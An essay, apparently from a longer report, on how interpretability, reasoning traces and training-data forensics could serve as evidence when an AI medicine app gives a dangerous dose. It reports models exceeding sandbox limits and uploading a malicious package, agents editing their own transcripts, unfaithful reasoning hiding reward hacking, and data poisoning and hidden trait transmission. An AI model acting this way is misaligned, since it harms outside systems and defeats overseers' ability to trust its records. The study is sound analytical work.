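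The threshold must also be specific enough for a claimant to prove that the developer missed it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, forbids releasing a highly capable model until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". A claimant would struggle to prove a breach of such vague wording. The company's leaders can also reject the recommendations of its internal safety group, so a claimant should ask whether they did so before the release in question. If the medicine app's developer had promised a specific limit, such as no more than one dangerous answer in 100,000 medicine conversations, it would have allowed itself 20 a month. Monitoring records showing 100 a month would then be strong evidence of a defect.

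Cancelling a model's release can help a developer defend its other products, because passing a review is stronger evidence of safety if some models fail it. Suppose a review approves 95% of safe models. If it also approves 90% of defective ones, its approval has a likelihood ratio of 1.06 in favour of safety. If it approves half of the defective ones, the ratio is 1.9. One cancelled release shows that OpenAI's review can stop a model, but not how many defective models it lets through. It also provides no evidence about how the review handles medical advice, since the model failed for other reasons.

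## Explaining the behaviour from inside the model

Logs, tests and published reports record what the medicine app did, but they don't explain why it told a 71-year-old to double a dose. For that, the developer may turn to interpretability, which is research that explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings. It might try to prove one of three things:

- A harmless mechanism produced the answer. For example, the model misread a number in a leaflet that the app had looked up.
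- The model has no harmful disposition, such as a tendency to approve whatever dose an insistent user suggests.
- A particular input triggered the answer, such as somebody else's prescription that the user had pasted into the conversation.

Proof that a harmful answer came from an ordinary error, such as misreading a leaflet, is a limited defence under the EU directive, because liability depends on how safe the product was and such an error can still put a patient in hospital. This proof would be more useful against a claim for punitive damages in the United States. Proof that the model has no harmful disposition would bear directly on the presumed defect, but it is much harder to obtain.

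The trigger for an answer is easier to find, but finding it can hurt the developer's case. The developer can blame something outside the app if the pasted prescription triggered the answer, but if the trigger was "my doctor is away this week", the developer has shown that an ordinary remark makes the app dangerous.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that nobody knows precisely why a model makes the choices it does. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding a model's mechanisms. Lindsey's reasons include a growing need to investigate misbehaviour and a concern that models will do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey also acknowledges that a complete account has proved difficult. The team now concentrates on safety work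 that could bring benefits within 18 months. Its tools for translating internal activity into text already support the company's monitors, but the team does not consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. According to Smith's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's team had turned away from full reverse-engineering a year earlier.

### Probes

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. For each token, every layer produces a list of numbers, often thousands of them, and passes it to the next layer. These numbers are the model's activations. A probe is a simple formula that looks for a pattern in them. An expert could build one for the medicine app using the standard method that Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, describe:

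1. Collect examples and label them, say 1,000 answers that give in to a user's pressure and 1,000 that do not.
2. Run the model on each example and save the activations from one layer.
3. Fit a formula that gives each number a weight and turns the total into a probability that the answer gave in.
4. Check the formula on new examples, then apply it to the disputed conversation.

A probe with a high overall score can still miss many cases when it is set to raise few false alarms. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe designed to detect when AI agents had falsified information. It scored 0.979, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. But when the researchers set it to wrongly flag only 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification. At 1%, it caught 18.9% of them.

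If every harmless answer had an independent 2% chance of being flagged, the probe would flag at least one answer in 73% of harmless conversations of 64 exchanges (1 − 0.98^64). The absence of a flag would also prove little, since the probe missed 43% of the falsified runs at that setting.

The agents in this test ran on Google's Gemini, but the activations came from another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, which processed the transcripts afterwards. A claimant's expert could therefore try the same method without access to the developer's model. The result would show how a different model represents the text, which is weaker evidence of what happened inside the model that wrote it.

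*Telling FIBS* (2026) reported more favourable results when it compared probes with monitors that read an agent's text. At a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe for each agent flagged more of the steps taken after sabotage began than the monitors did.

A probe's results depend heavily on the examples used to build it, so an expert could honestly present opposite results. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), probes built from a mixture of obedient and deceptive contexts separated true statements from false ones perfectly, scoring 1.000. Probes built only from obedient contexts scored near zero at the same layer, meaning they got almost every comparison backwards.

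### Feature dictionaries and circuit tracing

A probe can only find what the expert thought to look for, but an expert can build a feature dictionary without deciding that in advance. Researchers train a second network, usually a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each set of activations as the sum of a few entries from a very long list. They then label each entry, or feature, by looking at the texts that activate it most. One feature might respond to heart medicines and another to worried users.

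Rewriting a model's internal activity as features loses information. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best feature dictionaries of the time into a single layer usually cut a model's performance to that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. An explanation based on features may therefore leave out much of what the model was using.

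Circuit tracing follows the features through a single answer and estimates how much each contributed to the next. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They traced a path from "Dallas" through features for Texas to "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The researchers got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

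*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer example that is closer to the medicine case. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. Circuit tracing indicated that it had worked out the answer before using the tool, and that a feature for "ends in 91" then outweighed one for "ends in 92".

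If the medicine app had a dose calculator, the same method might show whether the model ignored it. Even if nothing in the model was aimed at causing harm, evidence that the app overrides its own safety tool would help a claimant.

### Interventions that change the behaviour

Probes and features show which internal activity accompanied an answer, but not whether that activity caused it. To show that it did, an expert has to change the activity and see whether the answer changes too.

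In a steering test, researchers add a pattern to a model's activations while it runs. They often get the pattern by subtracting the activations for one prompt from those for a contrasting prompt. The Google DeepMind talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes how a single pair of prompts could work where more ambitious methods had not.

Claude Opus 4.6 normally finished a couplet about grabbing a carrot with the word "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered the model by changing its internal pattern at the end of the first line from rabbit to mouse, and the model ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" instead. This worked only about half the time, and some of the verses were odd.

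A successful steering test proves that a pattern can cause a behaviour, not that it did so in the incident, because strong enough steering can make a model do things it would never do by itself. A failed test isn't conclusive either, because other parts of the model may compensate. McGrath and colleagues found in *The Hydra Effect* (2023) that when they disabled one layer of a model, later layers often partly made up for the loss.

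Experts can also change the conversation instead of the activations. Anthropic did this in 2026 when it investigated four incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 was looking for secret text in a hacking exercise. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Its written reasoning mostly described the internet as a simulation throughout the incident.

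The investigators reran the model many times from the point just before it committed to this plan, adding clues that the internet was real. The share of runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. The experiment counted against a convenient explanation for the company, that the model had acted on a mistaken belief. Only a line stating outright that the target was on the public internet stopped the model from uploading the package by that route.

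In the medicine case, the experts could delete the pasted prescription from the recorded conversation and regenerate the last answer. Suppose the original version gives a dangerous dose in 15 of 500 runs and the edited version in none. If the deletion had made no difference, the experts would see 0 in 500 about once in 4 million attempts. This would be good evidence that the prescription contributed to the answer, though other pasted documents might have the same effect.

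The same technique can help a claimant. When Anthropic's investigators reminded Mythos 5 of the limits of its task, it stopped in 90% of runs if the reminder came right before its next action, but in only 40% if it came three turns earlier. An expert could test whether repeating the medicine app's safety instructions just before the 64th answer would have prevented the dangerous advice. If so, the claimant has found a safer, inexpensive design.

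### Tools that translate activity into text

The newest method, the natural language autoencoder, turns activations into sentences. It uses two copies of the model under study. One copy receives a list of activations and writes a description, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Anthropic explains that nobody can check directly whether the description is accurate, so training rewards descriptions that lead to a good reconstruction. The versions that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

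These tools have helped to explain real cases of unexpected behaviour. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model consistently represented the user as a Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. Researchers followed that lead and found faulty training data in which the questions had been translated into English but the answers had not.

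But the descriptions also often contain false statements, and further training did not make these less frequent. Given a passage about Korean history, for example, the tool named a source the passage did not mention. Broad themes are more often right than details, and a claim that recurs across several neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true. An expert who tells the court that the model "was thinking about the leaflet" should therefore show how often that theme appeared and what else the tool reported.

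Anthropic used the tool on the Mythos 5 incident. At 44 of the 234 actions where the model's text called the environment simulated, the tool's description suggested that the environment was real. For answers to later questions, some descriptions stated that the model was "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic noted that the tool may simply have described the text, since the model was writing an argument for continuing. It treated the internal evidence as only weakly suggestive.

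A related kind of tool lets the expert ask questions. *LatentQA* describes a model trained to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built tools of this kind, rewording a question shifted the scores by up to 10% either way, and the tools sometimes confidently gave invented answers. An unprompted description therefore deserves more weight than a "yes" to a leading question such as "Was the model trying to help the patient?"

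### Why finding nothing proves little

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested how well an automated investigator could find a fault that researchers had planted in a model. The model had learned to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers, which gave it quirks such as adding chocolate to recipes and not advising users to see a doctor. Investigators with the translation tool could find the underlying cause without seeing the training data. A feature dictionary did not reliably help, because it revealed individual quirks but not what connected them.

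The translation tool worked at a layer just before the middle of the model. At a later layer, its output included some of the quirks but never the cause. A competent expert who happened to choose the later layer could have truthfully reported that the tool had found no such cause.

The computation required also limits the search. The tool generates about 500 tokens for every token it examines, and becomes impractical for more than about 10,000 tokens. If each exchange with the medicine app averaged 250 tokens, the conversation would contain 16,000, so the expert would have to leave some out. In one of the researchers' tests, the tool detected a model's awareness of being tested less often than simply reading the model's text did, apparently because the researchers had used the tool on only 50 tokens from each long answer.

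Suppose, for illustration, that a search finds a harmful mechanism in 30% of the models that have one and wrongly reports one in 5% of those that don't. The search would then find nothing in 95% of models without a harmful mechanism and 70% of models with one, so an empty result is about 1.4 times as likely when there is no such mechanism. If the court had put the chance of a harmful mechanism at 60% before the search, an empty result would lower it to about 52%, while a positive result would raise it to 90%.

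Better tools could change those figures. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues as a working hypothesis that researchers misread the evidence when they concluded that models hopelessly tangle their concepts together, and that most neurons in even the largest models can now be understood. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises Goodfire's work but points out that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether its techniques apply to those laboratories' unpublished designs.

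Even if Cammarata is right, understanding most neurons would not prove that no combination of them will ever approve a dangerous dose. There may also be no single disposition to find, because the answer could have come from several ordinary tendencies that happened to favour it, such as agreeing with the user and continuing an earlier line of argument.

### What the model writes about its own reasoning

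Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. If the medicine app's log includes this text, both sides will want to read it. An expert can also ask the model afterwards why it recommended the dose. This later explanation is a different kind of evidence, because the model generates it only when asked. The original reasoning came before the answer and may have influenced it.

A model's written reasoning often omits what drove its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, it appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning 25% of the time and in DeepSeek R1's 39% of the time. In a separate experiment, models learned to exploit flaws in the researchers' scoring more than 99% of the time, but in most of the settings their reasoning disclosed this in fewer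 than 2% of cases.

If the app had a similar record to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its reasoning would not mention the pasted prescription 75% of the time even when the prescription had changed the answer. The omission would then be weak evidence that the prescription played no part, because it would be only about 1.3 times as likely in that case as when the prescription had changed the answer.

Newer models still leave relevant information out of what they write. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 hidden instructions that rewarded even numbers, and a user then asked for an odd one. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. In ten of 16 sets of tests, the translation tool found signs of test awareness above its background error rate, and in seven of those ten the model's text contained no such signs. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much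 better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

A model may also change its own record. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes the evaluator METR as reporting that the OpenAI agents that gained unauthorised access to outside systems in July 2026 had researched how to edit their transcripts. METR found small-scale tampering in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated and could not rule out having missed better attempts. The developer should therefore keep its logs where the model cannot write to them.

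Written reasoning is still useful evidence. Anthropic's investigators trusted it and the answers to follow-up questions more than their interpretability results, because researchers have the most experience with those two sources. If the app had written "the user is getting annoyed, so I'll agree to the higher dose", the developer would struggle to persuade a judge that pressure did not influence the app's answer.

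Explanations that a model gives after the fact are easier to doubt. In the 2025 circuit-tracing work, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit. When asked how it had done so, it described carrying the one, which is a plausible way to add but not the method it had used.

Mythos 5's answers also changed with how the investigators asked. It acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of answers, and in 27% when they presented the question as a private note that operators would not see. When it admitted some risk and they asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time.

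In July, Anthropic suggested that its models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It published this account quickly to disclose the incidents. It later wrote that it should have avoided such strong claims about a model's beliefs based only on the model's own statements about them. A developer that puts a similar explanation in its first court filing may have to retract it in front of a judge.

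### How a developer could shape the explanation

An expert has to choose a method, a layer, a set of examples and a threshold, and can try many combinations before writing the report. In one comparison in *Telling FIBS*, changing only the probe design moved the score from 0.89 to 0.98. Even sensible data cleaning involves judgment. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved the reliability, in their tests, of a tool that reads concepts from a model's layers. They did this partly by discarding groups of activations that produced poor readings and filtering out words they considered spurious. If an expert did the same in a lawsuit, the other side would want to see the discarded words.

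A developer could also tune an explanation to look innocent, as researchers have shown on simpler systems. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji and colleagues, 2019) showed how to search for a set of simple rules that closely matches an unfair model's decisions but appears fair. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues manipulated the explanations given by two popular tools, which feed a model altered copies of an input and measure which alterations change the model's output. The altered copies tend to look unnatural, so the researchers built a classifier that recognised them. It used race to decide real cases and an irrelevant feature to decide the altered ones, and the tools often gave the irrelevant feature as the reason.

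Those tools differ from the ones an expert would use on a language model today, but the developer could still influence the results. The developer trains the translation tool, picks the data for it, and could keep retraining it until the descriptions sounded harmless.

The claimant can rarely check such an explanation, because most of these methods require the model's weights and an ordinary user sees only text. Even invited investigators may lack access. METR could not query the main model involved in the July incident, and OpenAI told it that the company's own researchers could not either. Henry found no mention of interpretability in METR's 91-page report. A claimant who obtains a disclosure order should ask for supervised access to the model, because the developer's charts cannot be tested in the same way.

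With that access, the two experts could agree on the layers and thresholds in advance and each choose half of the conversations. The court could also have someone plant a known fault in a copy of the model to test whether the developer's method finds it. If the method misses the planted fault, its results are poor support for a claim that the model has no faults. Whether a judge would admit the results as expert evidence is a separate question.

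### An official investigation and a contrary verdict in *Bookout v. Toyota*

In September 2007, Jean Bookout was leaving a highway in Oklahoma when her 2005 Toyota Camry failed to slow down. The crash injured her badly and killed her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Toyota blamed driver error, while Bookout and Schwarz's family blamed the software that controlled the throttle.

Toyota had unusually good evidence. After many complaints about sudden acceleration, the US road safety regulator asked NASA to examine the company's electronic throttle system. NASA's engineers analysed the software for months, and in February 2011 the government announced that they had found no electronic cause for dangerous acceleration.

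Michael Barr, the claimants' software expert, led a team that studied the source code in a guarded room for more than a year. He testified that a small corruption of memory could stop one of the program's tasks, leaving the throttle open, and that the car's safeguards would not always catch it. Toyota had led NASA to believe that the memory had a form of error correction, but Barr said the 2005 Camry lacked it. When the claimants' side deliberately shut down the task in a test car, the car kept accelerating. But Barr could not show that the task had stopped on the day of the crash, because such a failure would leave no trace once the car restarted.

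On 24 October 2013, the jury found for the claimants and awarded $3 million. Toyota settled before the jurors could decide on punitive damages.

A language model's behaviour would be harder for both sides to explain. Barr could read the engineers' code and point to a weakness in it, while a claimant's expert with a model's weights would have billions of numbers. The developer would have no readable code to answer with either, and an independent study that found no harmful mechanism would have the same gap as NASA's.

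NASA acknowledged in its report that the absence of proof against the throttle system "does not vindicate the system", and that no reasonable amount of analysis or testing could prove such software free of errors. Bookout and the Schwarz family won even though they carried the burden of proof. Under the EU directive, once a court had presumed a defect, Toyota would have had to use NASA's report to prove that the car was safe.

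## Tracing the behaviour to training data and training records

If nobody can find the cause of the dangerous dose in the model's weights, the parties can look for it in the model's training. OpenAI traced its models' habit of mentioning goblins by auditing the rewards and data behind it. The developer of the medicine app will hope its own records show that it trained the model on sound medical text.

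### The records and who can see them

| Record | Contents | A gap to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Data sources | Websites, licensed collections, users' conversations and text written by other models | Which model wrote the machine-written text |
| Filters | Rules and programs that removed material before training | Samples of what each filter removed and kept |
| Human ratings | Answers that people compared, their choices and their instructions | Whether any of the raters knew about medicines |
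| Reward rules | What earned a high or low score in post-training | Versions that the developer tried and dropped |
| Training runs | Order of the data, settings, random seed and restarts | Runs that someone stopped early |
| Checkpoints | Copies of the weights saved during training | Copies that staff deleted to save space |

The AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to document where their data came from and how they selected, labelled and cleaned it, once the postponed rules for those systems apply. Companies that make general-purpose models already have to keep similar documentation, but they have to give it to the AI Office on request, not to claimants, who would need a court order to see it.

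The same companies must also publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets a "common minimal baseline" that requires little detail. A company states how much text it used by picking one of three ranges, and the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. A large company has to list only the top 10% of the domains it scraped, ranked by amount of content, so the summary could easily leave out a forum full of bad advice about heart drugs.

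### What the developer would try to prove

The developer might use its filter logs to show that it removed harmful material. A record of deleting 40,000 pages of dubious dosage advice is good evidence of care, but it helps to rebut the presumption of a defect only if the deletions made the app safer.

The defendant might also argue that an outsider planted documents to corrupt the model. This could help it against punitive damages but would do little to rebut a presumption of defect, because a model released with a planted behaviour is still unsafe.

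Training records are most useful to a developer that supplied its model to another business. If the version it supplied answers safely but the version that business retrained does not, the developer can point to the retraining as a cause outside its control.

Each of these arguments needs a link between particular data and the dangerous answer.

### Estimating what one example contributed

Training data attribution estimates how a model's output would change if a particular example had been missing from its training. The direct method is to remove the example, retrain the model and compare the outputs, which would take a million retrainings to test each of a million examples.

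Influence functions approximate the result without retraining. For a training example *z* and a disputed answer *q*:

influence = ∇L(*q*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(*z*)

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a piece of text. The gradient, ∇L, gives how the loss changes with each weight, and therefore how training on that text would change the weights. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the loss curves, and multiplying by its inverse adjusts for the loss being more sensitive to some weights than others. A high score means that training on the example and training on the answer would change the weights in the same direction, so removing the example should make the answer less likely.

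In a model with only two weights, ignoring H, if the answer pushes the weights by (1, 1) and an example pushes them by (2, 1), the example's score is 1 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 3. An example that pushes them by (1, −1) scores 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0.

The formula assumes that training stopped where the loss could fall no further. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers rarely train that long. The calculation is also enormous. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026) reports that one gradient for a model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes. At that size, the gradients for a million examples would fill 16 million gigabytes. Experts therefore work with compressed gradients and an approximation of H.

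### How well the estimates match retraining

Researchers check estimates of how training examples affect a model's behaviour by removing random groups of examples, retraining, and comparing the predicted ranking of effects with the actual one. A score of 1 means the rankings match perfectly, and 0 means they match no better than chance. *MAGIC* (2025) introduced a method that scored close to 1 when the researchers removed about 1% of the data, while older methods often scored below 0.4.

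That accuracy may not survive a long training run. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) applied the method to small models learning arithmetic, where it scored 0.86 to 0.99 over windows of 100 training steps but only 0.17 to 0.22 over a full run of about 30,000. The rankings of individual blocks of text did not carry over to a second run with a different random seed, but patterns for whole categories of data did. When the researchers deleted every worked example from a later stage of training, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they deleted the same amount of data at random.

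An expert can therefore blame a category of data, such as transcripts from a patient forum, with more confidence than they can blame a single page. Repetition is another reason for caution. If 50 websites repeat the same bad advice, removing one changes almost nothing, even though the 50 together may have caused the behaviour. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) found that such redundancy lowers the accuracy of attribution.

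Almost nobody can check these scores by retraining a model of commercial size. Heo and colleagues tested their compression method on models with up to 32 billion weights, but considered retraining "computationally prohibitive" at that scale and compared their scores with another approximation instead.

Sindlinger and colleagues trained pairs of small models with and without chosen material, so they knew the right answer. For facts linking two things, such as a city and its country, at most 35% of the ten highest-ranked sentences mentioned both. Many of the others mentioned only one and may have contributed indirectly, but the researchers warn of "unwarranted blame".

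Even a training example identified as influential may not have the predicted effect. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the fine-tuning examples that most affected whether four open models would decline unanswerable questions. Deleting those examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the answers in them worked much better. A court would want to know how a model would have behaved without particular examples, and the method could not reliably predict this, even though it had found examples that mattered.

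An attribution score can suggest which training data caused a behaviour, but it does not prove the link. To test it, the developer can return to the checkpoint saved before the suspect training stage and repeat that stage without the suspect data, using several random seeds. This is realistic for a short round of fine-tuning but hardly ever for pre-training.

### Harmful behaviour from harmless-looking data

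Even if the developer proves that its training data contained no dangerous medical advice, the model may have learned to give such advice from other data. After Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code, it gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects about 20% of the time. The same code produced a rate of about 50% in the newer GPT-4.1. A filter for bad medical advice would not have removed any of that code.

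The 20% rate comes from only eight selected questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a rate of 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

A developer could also object that nobody trains a commercial model on insecure code alone. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites researchers who call such narrow training an unrealistic stand-in for the full process and recommend mixing in ordinary data. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues tested such mixtures in *Conditional misalignment* (2026). In one experiment, 20% of the training data consisted of fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The resulting version of GPT-4o gave no harmful answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were harmful when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

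The same thing happened with code. After training on 20% insecure code and 80% good conversations, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but to 22.3% when its instructions asked for answers in the form of Python code. Some of the effect remained when only 5% of the data was insecure, and it also persisted after further training on 10,000 good conversations. Mixing in good conversations had mostly hidden the problem from ordinary tests, so a claimant who learns that the medicine app's training data included, say, veterinary dosing tables should ask an expert to test conversations that mention animals.

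Removing part of the bad data may not achieve much either. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, trained a model on bad career advice until about 45% of its answers to broader questions were misaligned. They then retrained it on reduced versions of the data, with 12 runs for each version:

- Removing a random 20% barely changed the rate.
- Removing the 20% that attribution ranked as most influential cut it to about 40%.
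- Removing the 20% ranked as least influential raised it to almost 55%.

Training on just 5% of the bad advice produced roughly the full effect. The rankings worked best on the model that had produced them, so a claimant's expert who has to use a substitute model will get weaker results.

Filtering training examples by their content can miss those that make a model unsafe. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of removing 20% of a public training set of 939,343 examples. When a language model chose the most harmful-looking examples for removal, a standard attack on the retrained Qwen model succeeded 47.3% of the time, compared with 47.7% with no filtering. Removing the examples whose gradients most resembled those of unsafe answers lowered the success rate to 37%. Scoring the whole set took about an hour on eight processors.

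The attack is designed to trick a model into answering harmful requests, so the result does not directly apply to a patient asking an honest question. But the method requires few resources, and a claimant could cite it as a precaution the developer should have taken.

### Traits passed on by another model

Developers often train models on text that other models wrote. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, found that such text can pass on a trait it never mentions, an effect they call subliminal learning. They instructed one model to prefer owls and had it write only sequences of numbers. After training on those numbers, a second model named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

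Harmful tendencies also passed from teacher to student. The researchers took a teacher that had become misaligned after training on insecure code, and removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its output. About 10% of the student's answers to neutral questions were still misaligned. In a more realistic version, the teacher wrote worked solutions to school mathematics problems, and the researchers discarded every wrong or suspicious one. The student's answers were misaligned about 8% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of well-behaved teachers.

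The effect appeared only when teacher and student came from the same base model or closely matched ones. The researchers proved that if two models start from the same weights and the teacher takes one small training step, a student that imitates the teacher's output on any subject will almost always move towards what the teacher learned, and never away from it. The proof covers small steps, but real training takes many large ones.

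Others dispute how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes earlier work that traced the transfer to a few positions in the text where teachers with different traits would have chosen different tokens. Hiding those positions from the student mostly prevented the transfer.

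For the medicine app, the name and version of every model that wrote training text may therefore matter more than the text itself, because a cardiologist could read all of it and still miss the source of the problem.

### Planted documents

Data poisoning is the deliberate insertion of harmful examples into training data, often to create a backdoor, a behaviour that stays hidden until a particular trigger appears. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that about 250 documents were enough to poison models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. People had previously assumed that an attacker needed to control a certain percentage of the data, which would make large models safer.

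The backdoor in the largest experiments only made the model produce gibberish, so planting subtle medical advice could take more documents. Even so, the finding undermines the common reassurance that reviewers sampled the training data and found nothing. If a developer's data contained 200 million documents, 250 of them planted, reviewers who read a random 100,000 would have only a 12% chance of seeing at least one planted document. Finding none would therefore be almost no evidence that the data was clean.

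A developer that blames data poisoning has to find the poisoned documents in its training data. It should also be able to identify the trigger and show that it appeared in the user's conversation. Without this evidence, poisoning could be used to explain almost any bad answer.

### Predicting side effects before training

Researchers have begun to predict these effects from the data. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) tested a method on innocent-looking data that gave models a hidden preference. For a preference for pandas, checks based on keywords and meaning predicted a rate of 0%, while the new method predicted 23.2%. The rate after training was 63.4%. The method predicted the direction of the effect correctly but badly underestimated its size. Even so, the prediction would have given the developer reason to look further.

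*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) has a language model read a dataset and list the changes in behaviour it would expect from training on it, including on unrelated subjects. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) examines a model after training and finds that the rate of a trait in the training domain often predicts its rate elsewhere. If such checks become routine, a developer that skipped them will find it harder to rely on the development-risk defence.

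### Dating the behaviour with checkpoints

An expert can test a model's saved checkpoints to find when a behaviour appeared. Betley and colleagues tested an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, every ten steps as it trained on either secure or insecure code. Models trained on the two kinds of code behaved alike at first and began to diverge after about 40 steps.

In the medicine case, an expert could replay the final exchange 500 times on each saved version. The results here are invented.

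| Version | Dangerous answers in 500 replays |
|---|---|
| January, after training on selected examples | 0 |
| February, after training on human ratings | 14 |
| March release | 14 |
| June update, which answered the user | 15 |

The ratings are now the obvious suspect, perhaps because the raters preferred answers that agreed with them. The June update is largely cleared.

This evidence would hurt the developer more than help it. The fault existed at release, a ten-minute test in February could have revealed it, and the January version suggests that a safer design was possible, although the developer could reply that the January version was worse in other ways. The same table would be strong evidence for the developer if the zeros continued through the March release and the 15 appeared only after a deployer had retrained the model.

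The date does not prove that the ratings alone caused the behaviour, because they may have brought out something the model had learned in pre-training. The expert must also test the version that answered the user, not just a later one, which may look clean only because it has had more training since the incident. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports that ordinary training data wore away a trained-in behaviour when researchers added the data afterwards, but not when they mixed it in from the start.

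### Missing versions and records written afterwards

The developer decides which checkpoints to keep. It may have an innocent reason for deleting some, since one copy of a model with a trillion weights takes up about 2 terabytes. But gaps can also help the developer's case. If it has kept checkpoints from January and June but not February, it can blame the behaviour on whichever training stage in between suits it.

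Outsiders cannot compare a closed model with its earlier versions unless the company provides them. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) tested whether post-training makes models invent more references, but had to use open models for its main tests because companies with closed models do not offer a version from before post-training. A claimant should therefore ask for the intermediate versions early and by name.

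Sometimes the developer can recreate a missing checkpoint by retraining the model. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) recorded a hash of the model every 100 steps without saving the model itself, then retrained from the same random seed and confirmed that the hashes matched. The models were small, and rounding differences between runs would make an exact match much harder for a large one. But recording the hashes takes few resources, and without them nobody can tell whether a recreated checkpoint matches the original or merely suits the developer's case.

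Documents about training data also warrant suspicion. Suppose a developer produces a description of its training data which says that unsafe dosage advice was removed before the March release. If staff wrote that description in 2028, after the claim, it depends on what they remember and on what they now know would help the developer's case. The edit history may show when someone added the sentence about dosage advice. Because filters change, the developer should also be able to produce the version that ran before the release and run it again on the original data.

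### Proof of training

Researchers have proposed ways to prove which data went into a model. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a training ledger that applies the hash chain to training. The developer first publishes hashes of the whole dataset and the starting weights. After each step, or at chosen checkpoints, it records which documents it used, the test results and a hash of the new weights. An auditor can later confirm that the dataset matches its hash, the chain is unbroken and ends at the released model, and the recorded results fit the entries.

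*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) notes that statistical tests on a finished model cannot reliably confirm or rule out that a particular record was in its training data, so the developer has to commit to a ledger of that data beforehand. The ledger alone is not enough, because the developer could list one batch of documents and train on another. An auditor with the saved weights can catch this by repeating a few randomly chosen training steps.

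Zero-knowledge proofs let someone prove a statement about a secret without revealing it, so a company could use them to avoid handing over its data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which a company commits to its dataset and weights, proves that the weights were trained on that dataset, and later answers an auditor's questions about them. A court could then learn whether a withdrawn leaflet was in the data without seeing the rest, which would deal with many objections about trade secrets. However, the proofs take a lot of computation, and some methods work only for tiny models.

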